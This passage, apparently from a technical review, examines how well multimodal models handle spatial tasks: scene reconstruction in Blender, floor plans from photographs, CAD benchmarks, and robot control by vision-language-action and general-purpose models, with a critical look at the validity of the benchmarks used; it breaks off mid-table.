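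Mixing data sources can also lower accuracy. In the camera experiment on 3D boxes, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL 3B on ScanNet alone and then on ScanNet together with five other collections. The F1 score on ScanNet test pictures fell from 45.7 to 35.4. Each collection uses cameras with different typical focal lengths, so the mixture gives contradictory information about distance to a model that doesn't know which camera took each picture. VG-LLM, a model with a built-in source of 3D features, scored nearly the same with and without the extra collections (46.0 and 46.5), but it failed as badly as Qwen2.5-VL when the test pictures were shrunk.

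Spatial training may also damage other abilities. Mallahnezhad and colleagues cite a model whose score on MME, a general test, fell from 2323 to 2163 after training on the SPAR-7M dataset. A matched control, needed to separate the effect of the spatial data from that of further training, scored 2186, so most of the loss came from the further training.

### How often researchers check

Mallahnezhad and colleagues audited how the teams behind the 28 datasets in their survey had tested their models.

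| Check | Datasets, out of 28 |
|---|---|
| Tested general abilities again after the training | 20 |
| Main test independent of the team's own training pipeline | 10 |
| Some test of robustness, such as new rooms or reworded questions | 8 |
| Measured human performance | 6 |

Only SenseNova-SI's team tested for shortcuts by withholding the images or reordering the answers. Ten teams used an independent test. Nine of them also rechecked general abilities, and four of those nine tested robustness as well. None of the ten measured human performance themselves, though some of their benchmarks already had human scores.

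Independence matters because training and test questions from the same pipeline share wording, object lists, typical answers and rules for discarding unclear cases. They can also share errors. If the depth model in the earlier example also produced the test labels, the answer key might put the mug and the lamp 1.50 m apart when the true distance is 1.25 m. A trained model that reproduced the mistake would get full marks, while a model that correctly answered 1.25 m would be marked 16.7% off and score 0.7 under VSI-Bench's rule.

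A model trained on questions like those in the test would be expected to improve for that reason alone, so the gain is little evidence of spatial understanding. Using new photographs does not solve this problem if the same software writes both the training and test questions.

A more informative experiment would train two copies of one model on the same photographs. The first copy would practise judging distances and left and right from the camera's position, while the second would answer the same number of questions about colours and names. Neither would be trained on questions about other viewpoints. Other researchers would then write viewpoint questions by hand about buildings new to both copies, with pictures from a different camera. If the first copy did better, shared templates, familiar rooms or extra training alone could not explain its lead. The researchers would also have to repeat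 the test without the pictures, because any lead that remained would come from the questions.

Sparkle trained models on direction, distance and location in simple two-dimensional layouts, and the models got better at finding shortest paths, which they had not been trained to do. Spatial-DISE found less transfer when the training was narrow. Models trained only on changes of viewpoint gained little on unrelated spatial tasks or did worse, while models trained on the whole dataset, which covers several kinds of spatial question, improved on every outside test.

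## Inverse graphics: rebuilding a scene or a floor plan from pictures

Researchers call the task of rebuilding a scene from pictures inverse graphics. Like drawing by code, it requires a model to choose a position for every object, but here the result also has to match the given pictures. Computer graphics turns a description of a scene into a picture, and inverse graphics recovers a description that would produce a given picture:

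θ\* = argmin over θ of d(render(θ), picture)

θ is the full list of scene settings, such as the shape, colour and position of each object, the lamps and the camera. The function render(θ) gives the picture a graphics program draws from those settings, d measures how much two pictures differ, and θ\* is the list of settings with the smallest difference. *Vision-as-Inverse-Graphics Agent via Interleaved Multimodal Reasoning* (Yin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Larry Roberts's 1963 MIT thesis on scenes made of simple blocks.

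### Adjusting numbers or writing code

One way to solve the problem is gradient descent. The program starts from a guess, works out how a tiny change in each setting would change d, and moves every setting slightly in the direction that reduces d. This allows very fine corrections but needs a good starting guess. Suppose that in one row of the target picture, a dark ball covers columns 100 to 149, while the program's first guess puts it at columns 300 to 349. The two rows differ in 100 pixels, and they still differ in 100 if the guessed ball moves one column to the left, so the comparison doesn't show which way to move it. If the two balls already overlapped by ten columns, the rows would differ in 80 pixels, and each further step in the right direction would remove two more.

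A language model that can see the picture avoids this problem. It recognises the ball and can immediately write code that puts one near the left edge. But its coordinates are only roughly right, and a model that writes the code in a single pass never sees the rendered result. Several recent systems therefore let the model look at the result and revise the code.

### VIGA: write, render, inspect

VIGA, a system by Yin and colleagues, uses existing multimodal models without further training. The model controls Blender, a free 3D graphics program, by writing Python code. In each round, it compares the target picture with its notes, plans the next change and writes a complete program for the scene, which Blender runs to draw the result. The model then inspects the scene with tools that don't alter it. It can move the camera, zoom in on an object or hide whatever blocks the view. It records the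 most important mismatches for the next round.

VIGA keeps only the most recent rounds in the model's prompt, because a long record of old attempts distracts the model. This loses little information, because the latest program contains all the earlier edits. The recent rounds help with fine adjustments. In one example, a basketball cuts into a table, and the model compares the heights it has already tried, 0.7 and 0.8, then chooses 0.75.

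To measure the benefit, Yin and colleagues built BlenderBench, 27 tasks in which the model must change a scene to match a target picture. Some tasks require only finding the right camera position, others require editing the scene as seen from a fixed camera, and the hardest combine the two. The team compared VIGA with a single pass and with BlenderAlchemy, an earlier system that also revises its work but keeps no memory of past rounds. VIGA and BlenderAlchemy can also produce four candidates at each step and continue from the best one. The table shows GPT-4o's results, which an AI judge scored from 0 to 5.

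| GPT-4o with | Camera position | Edits, fixed camera | Edits and camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 0.58 | 2.75 | 0.25 |
| BlenderAlchemy, one candidate | 1.75 | 3.08 | 0.67 |
| VIGA, one candidate | 1.44 | 3.58 | 1.53 |
| BlenderAlchemy, four candidates | 1.75 | 3.53 | 0.56 |
| VIGA, four candidates | 3.25 | 3.83 | 1.61 |

Looking at the result clearly helps, but the best score on the hardest tasks is still only 1.61 out of 5. The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 124.70% over a single pass, obscures this because it averages relative changes, so a rise from 0.25 to 1.53 counts as more than 500%. GPT-4o also both did the tasks and scored the results. Pixel comparisons agree with its scores on the camera tasks, where VIGA with four candidates cut the error from 48.16 to 5.47. The two measures disagree on edits from a fixed camera, where BlenderAlchemy with four candidates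 had a smaller pixel error than VIGA (1.95 against 2.94).

The gains were also uneven across kinds of edit, and were larger for lighting and materials than for placing objects or adjusting shapes. On BlenderGym, an older set of single-step edits, VIGA with four candidates reduced GPT-4o's pixel error by 66% on lighting and 65% on materials compared with a single pass, but by only 18% on placing objects. Qwen3-VL-8B also gained most on lighting and materials, and least on adjusting shapes (7%).

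All these scores come from tasks that start with an existing scene. Yin and colleagues give only example pictures, not scores, for reconstruction from an empty scene and for the effect of removing the memory. They used GPT-5 for the reconstructions and allowed up to 100 rounds, compared with 10 in the scored tests. GPT-4o failed most of the complex reconstructions, often because it never moved the camera to view the whole layout. VIGA can also import ready-made objects from specialised 3D generators, so an imported sofa's position in the room is evidence about the language model, but its shape is not.

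### Building the scene in stages

He, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking in Blender*, removed the specialised generators, so every shape had to come from the language model, Claude Opus 4.7. They also stopped the model from changing everything at once, because a badly placed lamp can make a correctly coloured mug look wrong, and a model free to change both may repaint the mug instead of moving the lamp.

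Their system first breaks the picture down into a tree of objects and parts, until each part resembles a simple solid such as a sphere, cube or cone. From this tree it builds four rough drafts of the scene and picks the most complete. It then improves the chosen draft in a fixed order:

1. the shape of each object, in up to five rounds;
2. materials and textures, in up to three rounds;
3. the arrangement of the objects, in up to three rounds;
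4. lighting, in up to two rounds.

In each stage, one copy of the model edits the scene and a second copy compares the result with the target. The second copy must list concrete mismatches and approve the work once the first has dealt with them. The code prevents some edits that belong to other stages. During the materials stage, for example, the model can change only materials.

He and colleagues compared the system with VIGA, both with and without its specialised tools, using the same language model throughout. They tested on seven computer-made scenes from a standard collection and 13 scenes centred on single objects. The staged system scored best on five of six measures of picture similarity in both sets. VIGA did better without its specialised tools on five of the six measures in both sets, partly because the language model often painted over the textures of the imported objects. The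 imported objects also had faults, such as a figure with a second face on the back of its head.

The reconstructions are still far from exact copies. One of the six measures, PSNR, is a logarithmic scale of pixel error:

PSNR = −10 × log₁₀(mean squared error)

where pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1. The staged system scored 13.58 on the first set, which corresponds to a typical error of about 21% of the full brightness range. VIGA without its tools scored 12.33, or about 24%. The staged system's lead was clearer on DINO, which measures whether two pictures have similar content (0.72 against 0.62).

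He et al. attribute the gain to the stages. But their system also differs from VIGA in its object tree, four drafts and checklists, and they don't report scores with individual parts removed. They acknowledge that an error in an early stage carries through to later ones, because the system doesn't go back, and that repeated model calls make it slow and expensive.

Neither these scores nor VIGA's measure depth. A single view doesn't determine depth, so a reconstruction can match the target picture perfectly even if its objects are at the wrong distances. He and colleagues had the true 3D models of some scenes, but they used them to align each reconstruction before rendering it from the true camera. One of their two alignment methods can bend a shape as well as move it, so this step may have removed some of the shape and depth errors that would matter to a robot. Rendering the unaligned reconstruction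 from a viewpoint the model had not seen would be a stricter test.

Some of the information needed to rebuild a scene is not in the picture. In one scene, a basket hid most of its contents. It held bread sticks, but the staged system filled it with round loaves, which fit the visible part equally well. Any system has to fill such gaps by guessing from what baskets usually contain, and a sensible guess can't be distinguished from knowledge until the scene is viewed from another angle.

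### Floor plans from photographs

A single picture leaves depth ambiguous, but several pictures of the same place can in principle determine it. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, released in May 2026, an AI agent must produce a floor plan of a flat from about 20 photographs of its interior. The agent has to work out which photographs show the same room, how the rooms connect and their relative sizes. It does this for 50 flats in sequence and can keep a notepad from one flat to the next.

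The plan must follow strict drawing rules, with black walls, green doors and one red dot in each room, so that a program can read it. The program turns the plan into a network of rooms joined by doors, compares it with the network of the true plan and computes

raw score = 0.5 × shared connections + 0.2 × doors per room + 0.1 × density of connections + 0.1 × number of rooms + 0.05 × number of doors + 0.05 × direction of doors

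Each part of the score ranges from 0 to 1. The first and largest part is the number of connections found in both plans, divided by the number found in either. Andon Labs then rescales the result so that a random baseline scores 0 and a perfect plan scores 1. The research group Epoch AI notes on its *Blueprint-Bench 2* page that the scoring doesn't use an AI judge or compare the drawings as images.

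The table shows some of the scores as they stood in late October 2026.

| | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.586 |
| People (12 flats only) | 0.586 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.544 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.512 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.497 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.419 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.362 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.265 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 0.000 |

Models have improved quickly on *Blueprint-Bench*. Most did no better than the random baseline on the first version (Petersson, Backlund and colleagues, 2025). GPT-5.5 led when the second version came out in May, and Gemini 4 Carbon reached the human score within six months.

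That tie is weaker evidence than it looks, because people drew only 12 of the 50 flats. If one of those 12 had scored 0.6 lower or higher, the human average would have moved by 0.05, enough to put it below Gemini 4 Argon or well above Gemini 4 Carbon.

A small error in size can also lower the score sharply. In the first version, the program identified rooms only by their rank in size. Suppose a flat has, from largest to smallest, a living room, bedroom, kitchen, hall and bathroom, and the hall opens onto all the others. The true connections are then 4–1, 4–2, 4–3 and 4–5. If someone draws every door correctly but makes the hall slightly larger than the kitchen, the hall becomes room 3 and the connections become 3–1, 3–2, 3–4 and 3–5. Only one of the seven distinct connections appears in both plans, so this part of the score falls from 1 to 0.14. A plan that ranks the sizes correctly but connects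 the bathroom to the bedroom instead of the hall scores 0.6.

In the first version, people's plans had all the connections between rooms right but lost points on ranking the rooms by size. The second version uses the same six parts and weights, so its human score probably also understates how well people reconstructed the flats. A model with the same total may have made worse mistakes, such as putting a door in the wrong room. In the May results, all models got about 90% on the number of rooms, but the weaker ones scored lower on which rooms connect.

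The score is lenient in other ways. It doesn't depend on a room's shape or its length in metres. A mirror image of the true plan also gets full marks, even though its left and right turns are swapped. Petersson and colleagues tried comparing wall positions directly but dropped the idea because small mistakes led to harsh and unpredictable penalties.

Flats follow common patterns, so a model can guess that a bathroom opens off a hall. The rescaling partly corrects for this. In the first version, the random baseline came from models that drew typical floor plans without seeing any photographs, so a score of zero already included ordinary guessing. But Andon Labs reports that the best models use the notepad to collect knowledge about typical layouts, which gives them a new source of guesses. Testing an agent with the notepad but no photographs would show how much of its score comes from that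 knowledge.

Petersson and colleagues chose the task because photographs of flats are common in training data, but developers don't train models to turn them into floor plans. If that is still true, a high score is good evidence of spatial understanding. They also keep most of the flats private, which makes direct training on the test unlikely. But they took the flats from property listings, which often show photographs next to a floor plan, so models trained on web data may well have learned from similar pairs.

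Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a Google model built for robotics, scored no better than random, so training for robotics evidently doesn't guarantee a good map of a flat. However, Andon Labs reports every score at or below the baseline as zero, and the scoring program cannot properly read a plan that breaks the drawing rules, so part of the failure may come from how the model drew the plan. GPT-4o did badly in the first version of the test because it broke those rules.

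Drawing and revising floor plans did not help agents in 2025 the way drawing and revising helped VIGA. GPT-5, working as an agent, looked at all the photographs, wrote a script to draw the plan and submitted it without looking at the result. Claude 4 Opus checked and redrew its plans but still scored no better than random, and on one flat it wrongly judged every room to be enclosed. VIGA's model can compare two pictures of the same kind, but a floor plan cannot be laid over a photograph to find the differences. To check a plan, a model has to work out what it implies for each photograph, which requires the skill being tested.

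### Computer-aided design

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it showed videos of 3D models that Astra had built, including a house, a circuit board, a game world and a car's transmission made in the design program FreeCAD (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). OpenAI selected these examples, and it states in a footnote to its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement that the clips are edited excerpts. They show that Astra can produce an impressive 3D model at least once, but not how often it succeeds. A picture of a transmission also doesn't show whether its gears would mesh.

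Language models have also been tested on computer-aided design (CAD). A CAD file records a part as a sequence of operations with exact dimensions, such as drawing a circle 20 mm wide and extending it into a cylinder, so a program can check the result against a reference. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 95.9% on the benchmark BenchCAD, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It lists 84.3% for Claude Fable 5.1, but on a modified version of the test. The announcement gives only one score per model, although BenchCAD contains four kinds of task that differ greatly in difficulty.

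*BenchCAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 17,900 programs for parts in 106 families, including gears, springs and bolts. Models answer questions about a part from pictures, answer the same questions from its code, edit the code as instructed, and write the code from four views of the part. In spring 2026, the best model scored 0.587 on questions about pictures, and a model given blank pictures scored 0.375. The best score with code instead of pictures was 0.838.

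The models usually got the overall shape right but the details wrong. They drew a bolt without its thread, and turned a twisted bracket into two plain brackets at right angles. One bearing cap had many of the right features but pointed along the wrong axis. Editing was easier, with a best score of 0.865 when the instruction was in words. When a picture of the finished part replaced the words, every model's score fell to nearly zero, because the picture shows the change but not its measurements.

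An independent test gives a more modest picture of Astra than OpenAI's figure. Chen, Xia and Mao (2026), in *Parametric CAD Bench v3*, set 13 combinations of model and agent software 100 tasks in FreeCAD. Each task has a geometry score g, which compares the part with a reference, and a specification score s, which checks its named dimensions. The task score is

2gs ÷ (g + s)

so a zero on either gives zero overall. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 61.0%, GPT-6 Astra 56.9% and Claude Fable 5.1 56.8%, and the differences are too small to rank the three models with confidence.

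| Task | Best average score | Attempts scoring zero, all 13 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Build a part from a written description | 55.5% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 22.6% |
| Build a part, then edit it | 44.4% (GPT-6 Astra) | 41.5% |
| Rebuild a part from an engineering drawing | 84.7% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 27.5% |

The strong result on drawings is the closest of the three to inverse graphics. But an engineering drawing shows a part from several sides with its dimensions written on it, so the model must read the numbers and combine the views but need not estimate any length by eye. It is still a spatial task, and it was hard for most systems, with eight of the 13 scoring 31% or less. Claude Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5, scored 62.6% with the same agent software.

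A low score on this test doesn't always mean a bad shape, because the scoring is strict. A part whose volume is off by 1% gets no credit for volume, and ten wrong or unmeasurable dimensions reduce the specification score to zero. Claude Fable 5.1 got all 44 dimensions of one connector right but scored 42% because its geometry score was only 0.265. On a flat plate with 18 openings, Opus 5.5 missed 12 of 86 dimensions and scored zero. The strictness is reasonable because small errors matter in engineering, but either part might look right at a glance in a picture.

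These scores also depend on the agent software that runs the model. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 31.1% on the drawings with one agent program and 17.5% with another. *CADMAGEDDON* (2026), a system for rebuilding CAD parts, reports that its mid-sized model falls well behind on the newer BenchCAD 2.0 when it runs in general-purpose agent software. *CADBench* (2026) found that most models do much worse on more complex shapes.

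Chen and colleagues warn that they can't rule out overlap between their tasks and the models' training data, because developers keep those data private. Zhang and colleagues could test the effect of overlap directly, since they trained their own model. They trained one copy of Qwen3-VL-2B on all 106 families of parts and a second on the same mixture without ten of them. The copies did equally well on the families both had trained on, where the volume shared by the built part and the true one was about 75% of their combined volume. On the ten withheld families, the first copy reached 76% and the second 46%. The second copy also used just 34% of the operations essential to those parts, compared with 99% for the first.

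Some skill carried over, since the model still reached 46% overlap on unfamiliar kinds of part, but most of its knowledge of how to construct a particular kind of part came from examples of that kind. The model is very small, and a larger one with broader training might need fewer examples, but outsiders cannot run the same experiment on GPT-6 Astra.

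## Robot models trained on manipulation data

Moving a robot arm is a stricter test of spatial ability than most questions about pictures, because an error of a few centimetres can make the gripper miss a cup. Most robot models learn to move an arm from manipulation data, which are recordings of robots carrying out tasks. A recording contains camera images, an instruction such as "open the drawer", and the gripper's position and orientation at each moment (the end-effector pose). Some recordings give joint angles instead. Researchers train a multimodal model further on such recordings until it outputs movements, and they call the result a vision-language-action model (VLA).

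### How a model outputs a movement

A language model produces tokens, so the simplest way to control a robot with one is to write movements as tokens. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, did this. Each command has eight numbers. One signals whether the task is finished, three give the distance to move along each axis, three give the rotation about each axis, and one sets the gripper's opening. RT-2 splits the range of every number except the finish signal into 256 equal bins and writes the bin's number as it would write a word. If the range for sideways movement were −10 cm to +10 cm, each bin would be 0.78 mm wide, and the model would write "166" for a movement of 3 cm, counting bins from 0. The largest version, with 55 billion weights, issued only one to three commands a second.

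Many later VLAs output continuous numbers. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design, in which a smaller network, the action expert, takes the multimodal model's activations as input and produces a short sequence of future movements at once. The action expert is trained by flow matching, in which it sees recorded movements mixed with random noise and learns which direction leads from the noise to the recording. To control a robot, it starts from pure noise and moves in small steps along the directions it predicts.

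Flow matching helps when a task has several good solutions. Suppose half the people who recorded demonstrations moved the arm to the left of a vase and half moved it to the right. A network that minimised its average error would learn the path in between and hit the vase. With flow matching, the model can produce a path on one side or the other.

### From ready-made skills to RT-2

In Google's SayCan (April 2022), a language model broke a request into steps that the robot already had skills for, and other software controlled the robot's movement. Williams recounts that to clean up a spill, the robot would first "obtain a rag" and then "navigate to the spill". The language model contributed general knowledge, such as that a placemat makes a poor rag. It did not locate the rag or work out how to grip it, so SayCan is little evidence of spatial ability in language models.

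Google built RT-2 in 2023 by training existing multimodal models on about 130,000 demonstrations that 13 robots had recorded over 17 months in an office kitchen. Brohan and colleagues gave the robot instructions that required knowledge missing from the demonstrations. Some named symbols ("place coke can above star"), some required reasoning (moving a banana to the number that equals three times two), and some named people in photographs. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts. RT-1 and VC-1 learned from the same demonstrations but did not start from a multimodal model.

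| | VC-1 | RT-1 | RT-2, 12 billion weights | RT-2, 55 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 11 | 16 | 36 | 82 |
| Reasoning | 10 | 16 | 43 | 46 |
| People | 13 | 20 | 43 | 53 |
| Average | 11 | 17 | 40 | 60 |

The larger RT-2 provides clearer evidence, because the smaller one's pretraining already included robot images from planning tasks. But most of these instructions test recognition. Once the model has found the photograph of Taylor Swift, it only has to move a can there, which it had learned from the demonstrations. Three instructions test spatial reasoning most clearly, by asking the robot to place a can close to, on top of or above a picture. The larger RT-2 succeeded in 93% of attempts and RT-1 in none, but each model made only 15 attempts across the three instructions.

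In tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, the 55-billion-weight RT-2 succeeded in 63% of attempts and RT-1 in 32%. RT-1 has only 35 million weights, so size could explain some of the gap. To measure the effect of pretraining at a fixed size, Brohan and colleagues trained a 5-billion-weight network on the robot demonstrations twice, once from scratch and once from weights pretrained on web data. On the same tests, the first succeeded in 9% of attempts and the second in 42%. This is strong evidence that web data helps a robot act, but the comparison exaggerates the benefit, because a network that large learns poorly from so few demonstrations alone. RT-1 is small enough to learn from them without web data, which is how it reached 32%.

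Brohan and colleagues found that RT-2 learned no new motions from web data. It did poorly at folding a towel, wiping with one, or grasping an object by its handle. In a separate object-pushing set-up, a version of the model moved to the correct pen and pushed it, but the pen rolled off the table.

### π0.5 and its successors

*π0.5* (2025), from Physical Intelligence, is the vision-language-action model (VLA) that later studies most often use for comparison. Its training added a written next step, such as "open the fridge door", to the overall instruction. Its successor, π0.7 (April 2026), has about 5 billion weights and learned from many types of robot, videos of people doing tasks, web data, and failed attempts by robots. Labels for speed, quality and mistakes mark which recordings are worth copying, and at test time the user can ask for fast, high-quality work.

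π0.7 can also receive a picture of how the scene should look a moment later, drawn by an image model from the current camera views. A picture shows where the gripper should hold the fridge handle, which the words "open the fridge door" leave out.

Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 folded a T-shirt on a robot for which the training data included no laundry folding, and did as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts with that robot. The same fold requires different arm movements on a different robot, so the model did generalise. But the task itself was not new, because other robots in the training data had folded laundry. π0.7 also loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task it had not practised, while a person coached it step by step.

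### Moving the camera and the objects

Most published scores for VLAs come from LIBERO, a benchmark that uses a simulated robot arm. *SVA-WAM* (2026) describes its four suites of ten tasks, which vary the layout, the objects, the goal or the number of steps. Models usually train on demonstrations of the same 40 tasks they are tested on. The target's starting position varies by less than 2 cm in one suite and by about 3 to 5 cm in the others, so a movement copied from a demonstration may nearly work.

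In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed one aspect of these tasks at a time and tested ten models without training them on the changes. The table shows the success rates of four of the models.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Room camera | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
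| Object layout | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 34.3 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Background textures | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 71.8 |

Changes in geometry reduced performance the most, and changes in appearance generally reduced it less. A wrist camera helped because it moves with the arm, so its view of the gripper stays the same when the room camera moves. Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, and some are, such as turning the camera by 2 to 10 degrees, but others are large, such as doubling the camera's distance.

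Further tests checked whether the models had memorised movements. Several models performed well with extra objects on the table but failed much more often when the target had moved. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object suite with a blank instruction as with the real one. When the instruction asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, the success rate fell almost to zero, and the models tended to fetch the original object.

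Fei and colleagues conclude that some models replay memorised trajectories without relying on visual feedback. However, success also fell almost to zero when they replaced all the camera images with black ones, and a model that only replayed a movement would not need images. Black images are unlike anything in training, so they may disrupt a model in other ways. Both results would make sense if the models used the images to recognise a familiar scene and then made roughly the movement that had worked there.

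Training on varied scenes makes robot models less sensitive to some changes in a scene. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 recordings of altered scenes. Its score with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but its score with an altered starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The training and test scenes came from the same generator, which probably made improvement easier. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a model that scored 91.1% on standard LIBERO scored 16.8% with moved cameras. Training on the same moments rendered from several viewpoints raised the latter score to 79.8%, so the model's failures with moved cameras came largely from the narrow range of viewpoints in its training data.

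Training on changed conditions protects a robot model only against the kinds of change it includes. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the robot's hardware, for example by wearing down the gripper pads, and found that training on visual changes did not help with faults that leave the camera images the same.

The output format also matters. Most models give movements in a fixed frame of reference, so changing the arm's starting position can change every number needed to grasp the same handle. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a model that chooses a local frame based on what it observes. It scored 66.0% with altered starting poses on LIBERO-Plus, while none of the ten models originally tested on that benchmark scored above 50.3%.

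Newer models are also less fragile overall. The best of the ten scored 69.6% across all the LIBERO-Plus changes. A 2026 model, ABot-M0, scored 80.0% without training on altered scenes, according to *RoboSeed* (2026). In October, *ΔWAM* (2026) reported 85.7% for π0.5 and 87.8% for its own model. But its own model scored only 60.9% with moved cameras and 58.4% with altered layouts.

Not all models ignore their instructions. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), rewording the instructions made no difference to the VLA GR00T N1.7, but its score fell from 61% to 42.5% as typing errors increased. Typing errors would not affect a model that ignored the text.

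### Changing the scene during the task

*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) alters the scene partway through a task, whereas the tests above alter it before the robot starts. The researchers ran each task once normally, then restored the same starting state, replayed the same movements until the gripper approached its target, and changed one thing. Any difference between the two runs therefore comes from that change and from what the robot did next.

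All 14 models did worse after the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points across 8,000 pairs of runs. π0.5's score fell from 79.7% to 65.7%. The 79.7% is lower than a typical LIBERO score because the tasks came from LIBERO-Plus and a similar test, *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), and were already altered.

π0.5 lost 24.2 points when the target or its destination moved, and 4.2 when only appearances changed or extra objects appeared. It still seems to have completed about half of the tasks in which something had moved. Unless most of the moves were small, it must have adjusted its path to the object's new position, which a memorised trajectory would not allow.

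Zhang and colleagues also compared moving the camera midway with moving it before the start. The table shows success rates over 1,000 tasks.

| | Camera not moved | Moved before the start | Moved midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2 | 1.3 | 12.4 |
| π0.5 | 79.5 | 51.3 | 55.3 |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5 | 68.8 | 72.6 |

HiMem-WAM is a world-action model, a newer type built on a video-generation model. It hardly depended on the camera's position, so not all models trained on manipulation data share this weakness. But world-action models as a group did no better than VLAs, and several lost more performance than π0.5 when the camera moved or the images became noisy.

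### Loss of general ability

Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) state in *AgentRoboCritic* that robot training also frequently degrades a model's existing ability to converse and to reason generally about images and text. They cite three earlier projects for this and do not measure it themselves.

Google first trained RT-2 on web data, then trained some versions only on robot demonstrations and others on a mixture in which about half the data came from the original web training. With 55 billion weights, the mixture raised success on unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms from 52% to 63%. With 5 billion, it made little difference (42% and 44%). Brohan and colleagues attribute the gain to the model forgetting less of what it had learned from the web. The evidence for this is indirect, because they measured success on robot tasks and did not compare the model's answers to the same questions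 about images before and after robot training.

Physical Intelligence uses another safeguard, called knowledge insulation. The action expert takes the multimodal model's activations as input, but its training errors do not change the multimodal model's weights. The multimodal model instead learns about movement by predicting movements as tokens, which is similar to how it first learned language.

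Neither method ensures that a model uses its knowledge of language. If the layout of a scene always reveals the task, using the instruction doesn't improve the model's predictions in training, just as the picture was of little use for answering the books questions in CV-Bench. Demonstrations of several tasks in the same scene would make the instruction useful.

### Fine-tuning on the tasks in the test

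Because models train on demonstrations of LIBERO's own tasks, a score of 97% does not show how much of the skill came from web data. A model could reach that score by drawing on its knowledge of objects or by learning 40 movements. The altered versions of the tasks distinguish these better, but a model can also pass them because its training covered similar camera positions. RT-2 isolates the effect of web data much more directly by comparing the same network with and without pretraining, but it used one type of robot and mostly simple picking and placing.

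A model that works on a new task without further training would be better evidence. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 did this in their own tests. Du and colleagues note that vision-language-action models typically need fine-tuning for each new task. In their tests without fine-tuning, π0.5 did substantially worse than the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra.

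## General-purpose models controlling robots: benchmark results

In direct robot control, a general-purpose model such as GPT-6 Astra chooses the robot's movements itself, without a separately trained robot model between it and the arm. If it can control the arm without the robot demonstrations used to train vision-language-action models (VLAs), its ability must have another source, possibly a general grasp of 3D space.

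### One turn of the control loop

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set-up, in which a model controls a simulated robot with two arms. On each turn, the model receives the instruction, pictures from a head camera and a camera on each wrist, and the position and orientation of both grippers. It outputs numerical commands, such as moving the right gripper to a height of 0.78 m and closing it. Ordinary software calculates the joint angles that put the gripper there, or returns an error if the arm cannot reach. The model then receives new pictures and a measurement of how far the gripper ended up from its target. The loop continues until the task succeeds, the model ends the attempt or the run reaches a limit, such as 100 turns.

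The difficult part is choosing the numbers, because the model receives no depth readings or object coordinates. If it misjudges an object's distance, it also misjudges the object's sideways position. With a focal length of 600 pixels, a cup that appears 120 pixels to the right of the image centre is 0.10 m to the right if it is 0.5 m away, and 0.12 m if it is 0.6 m away. The wrist cameras help the model correct its estimate because they get closer to the cup as the arm approaches.

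### Why the results after 3 September 2026 surprised roboticists

Roboticists had used language models mainly as planners, as in SayCan, and left the movements to other software. In an early experiment, GPT-4 wrote paths for a gripper, but separate models had to find the objects. In July 2026, Anthropic tested leading models on 40 simulated tasks from LIBERO. Zhang and colleagues report that the models made increasing progress on parts of the tasks but completed 0 to 5.5% of them when they controlled the arm directly.

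OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Williams reports that the following week an OpenAI employee gave it a cheap robot arm, some brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge to copy, and that its fifth painting was strikingly good. Haoxiang You, a PhD student at Yale, told Williams that Astra's abilities had "kind of shocked people", but he called it "not very useful" at present because it pauses for seconds before each movement.

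### RoboDojo

The most detailed early evidence comes from a benchmark that Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, had published in July. It has 42 simulated tasks for a pair of arms and 18 tasks for physical robots. The simulated tasks fall into five groups:

- Generalisation (12 tasks) changes the background, lighting and objects, with up to 25 pieces of clutter on the table.
- Precision (8) includes inserting tubes and plugging in a charger.
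- Long-horizon (8) requires many steps in a row, such as filling an egg holder.
- Memory (6) requires information that is no longer in view.
- Open (8) gives free-form instructions, such as completing an equation with the right block.

The developers also supply training data. Their leaderboard started with 30 specialised robot models and had 40 by 10 September.

Zhang and colleagues gave Astra 50 attempts at each simulated task, 2,100 in all, with no demonstrations. They tested GPT-5.5 in the same way and gave DeepSeek-Flash 10 attempts per task. The table shows the percentage of attempts that completed the whole task. The average gives each group equal weight.

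| Group | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.5 | DM0.5 | π0.5 | Best specialised model in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 8.2 | 17.0 |
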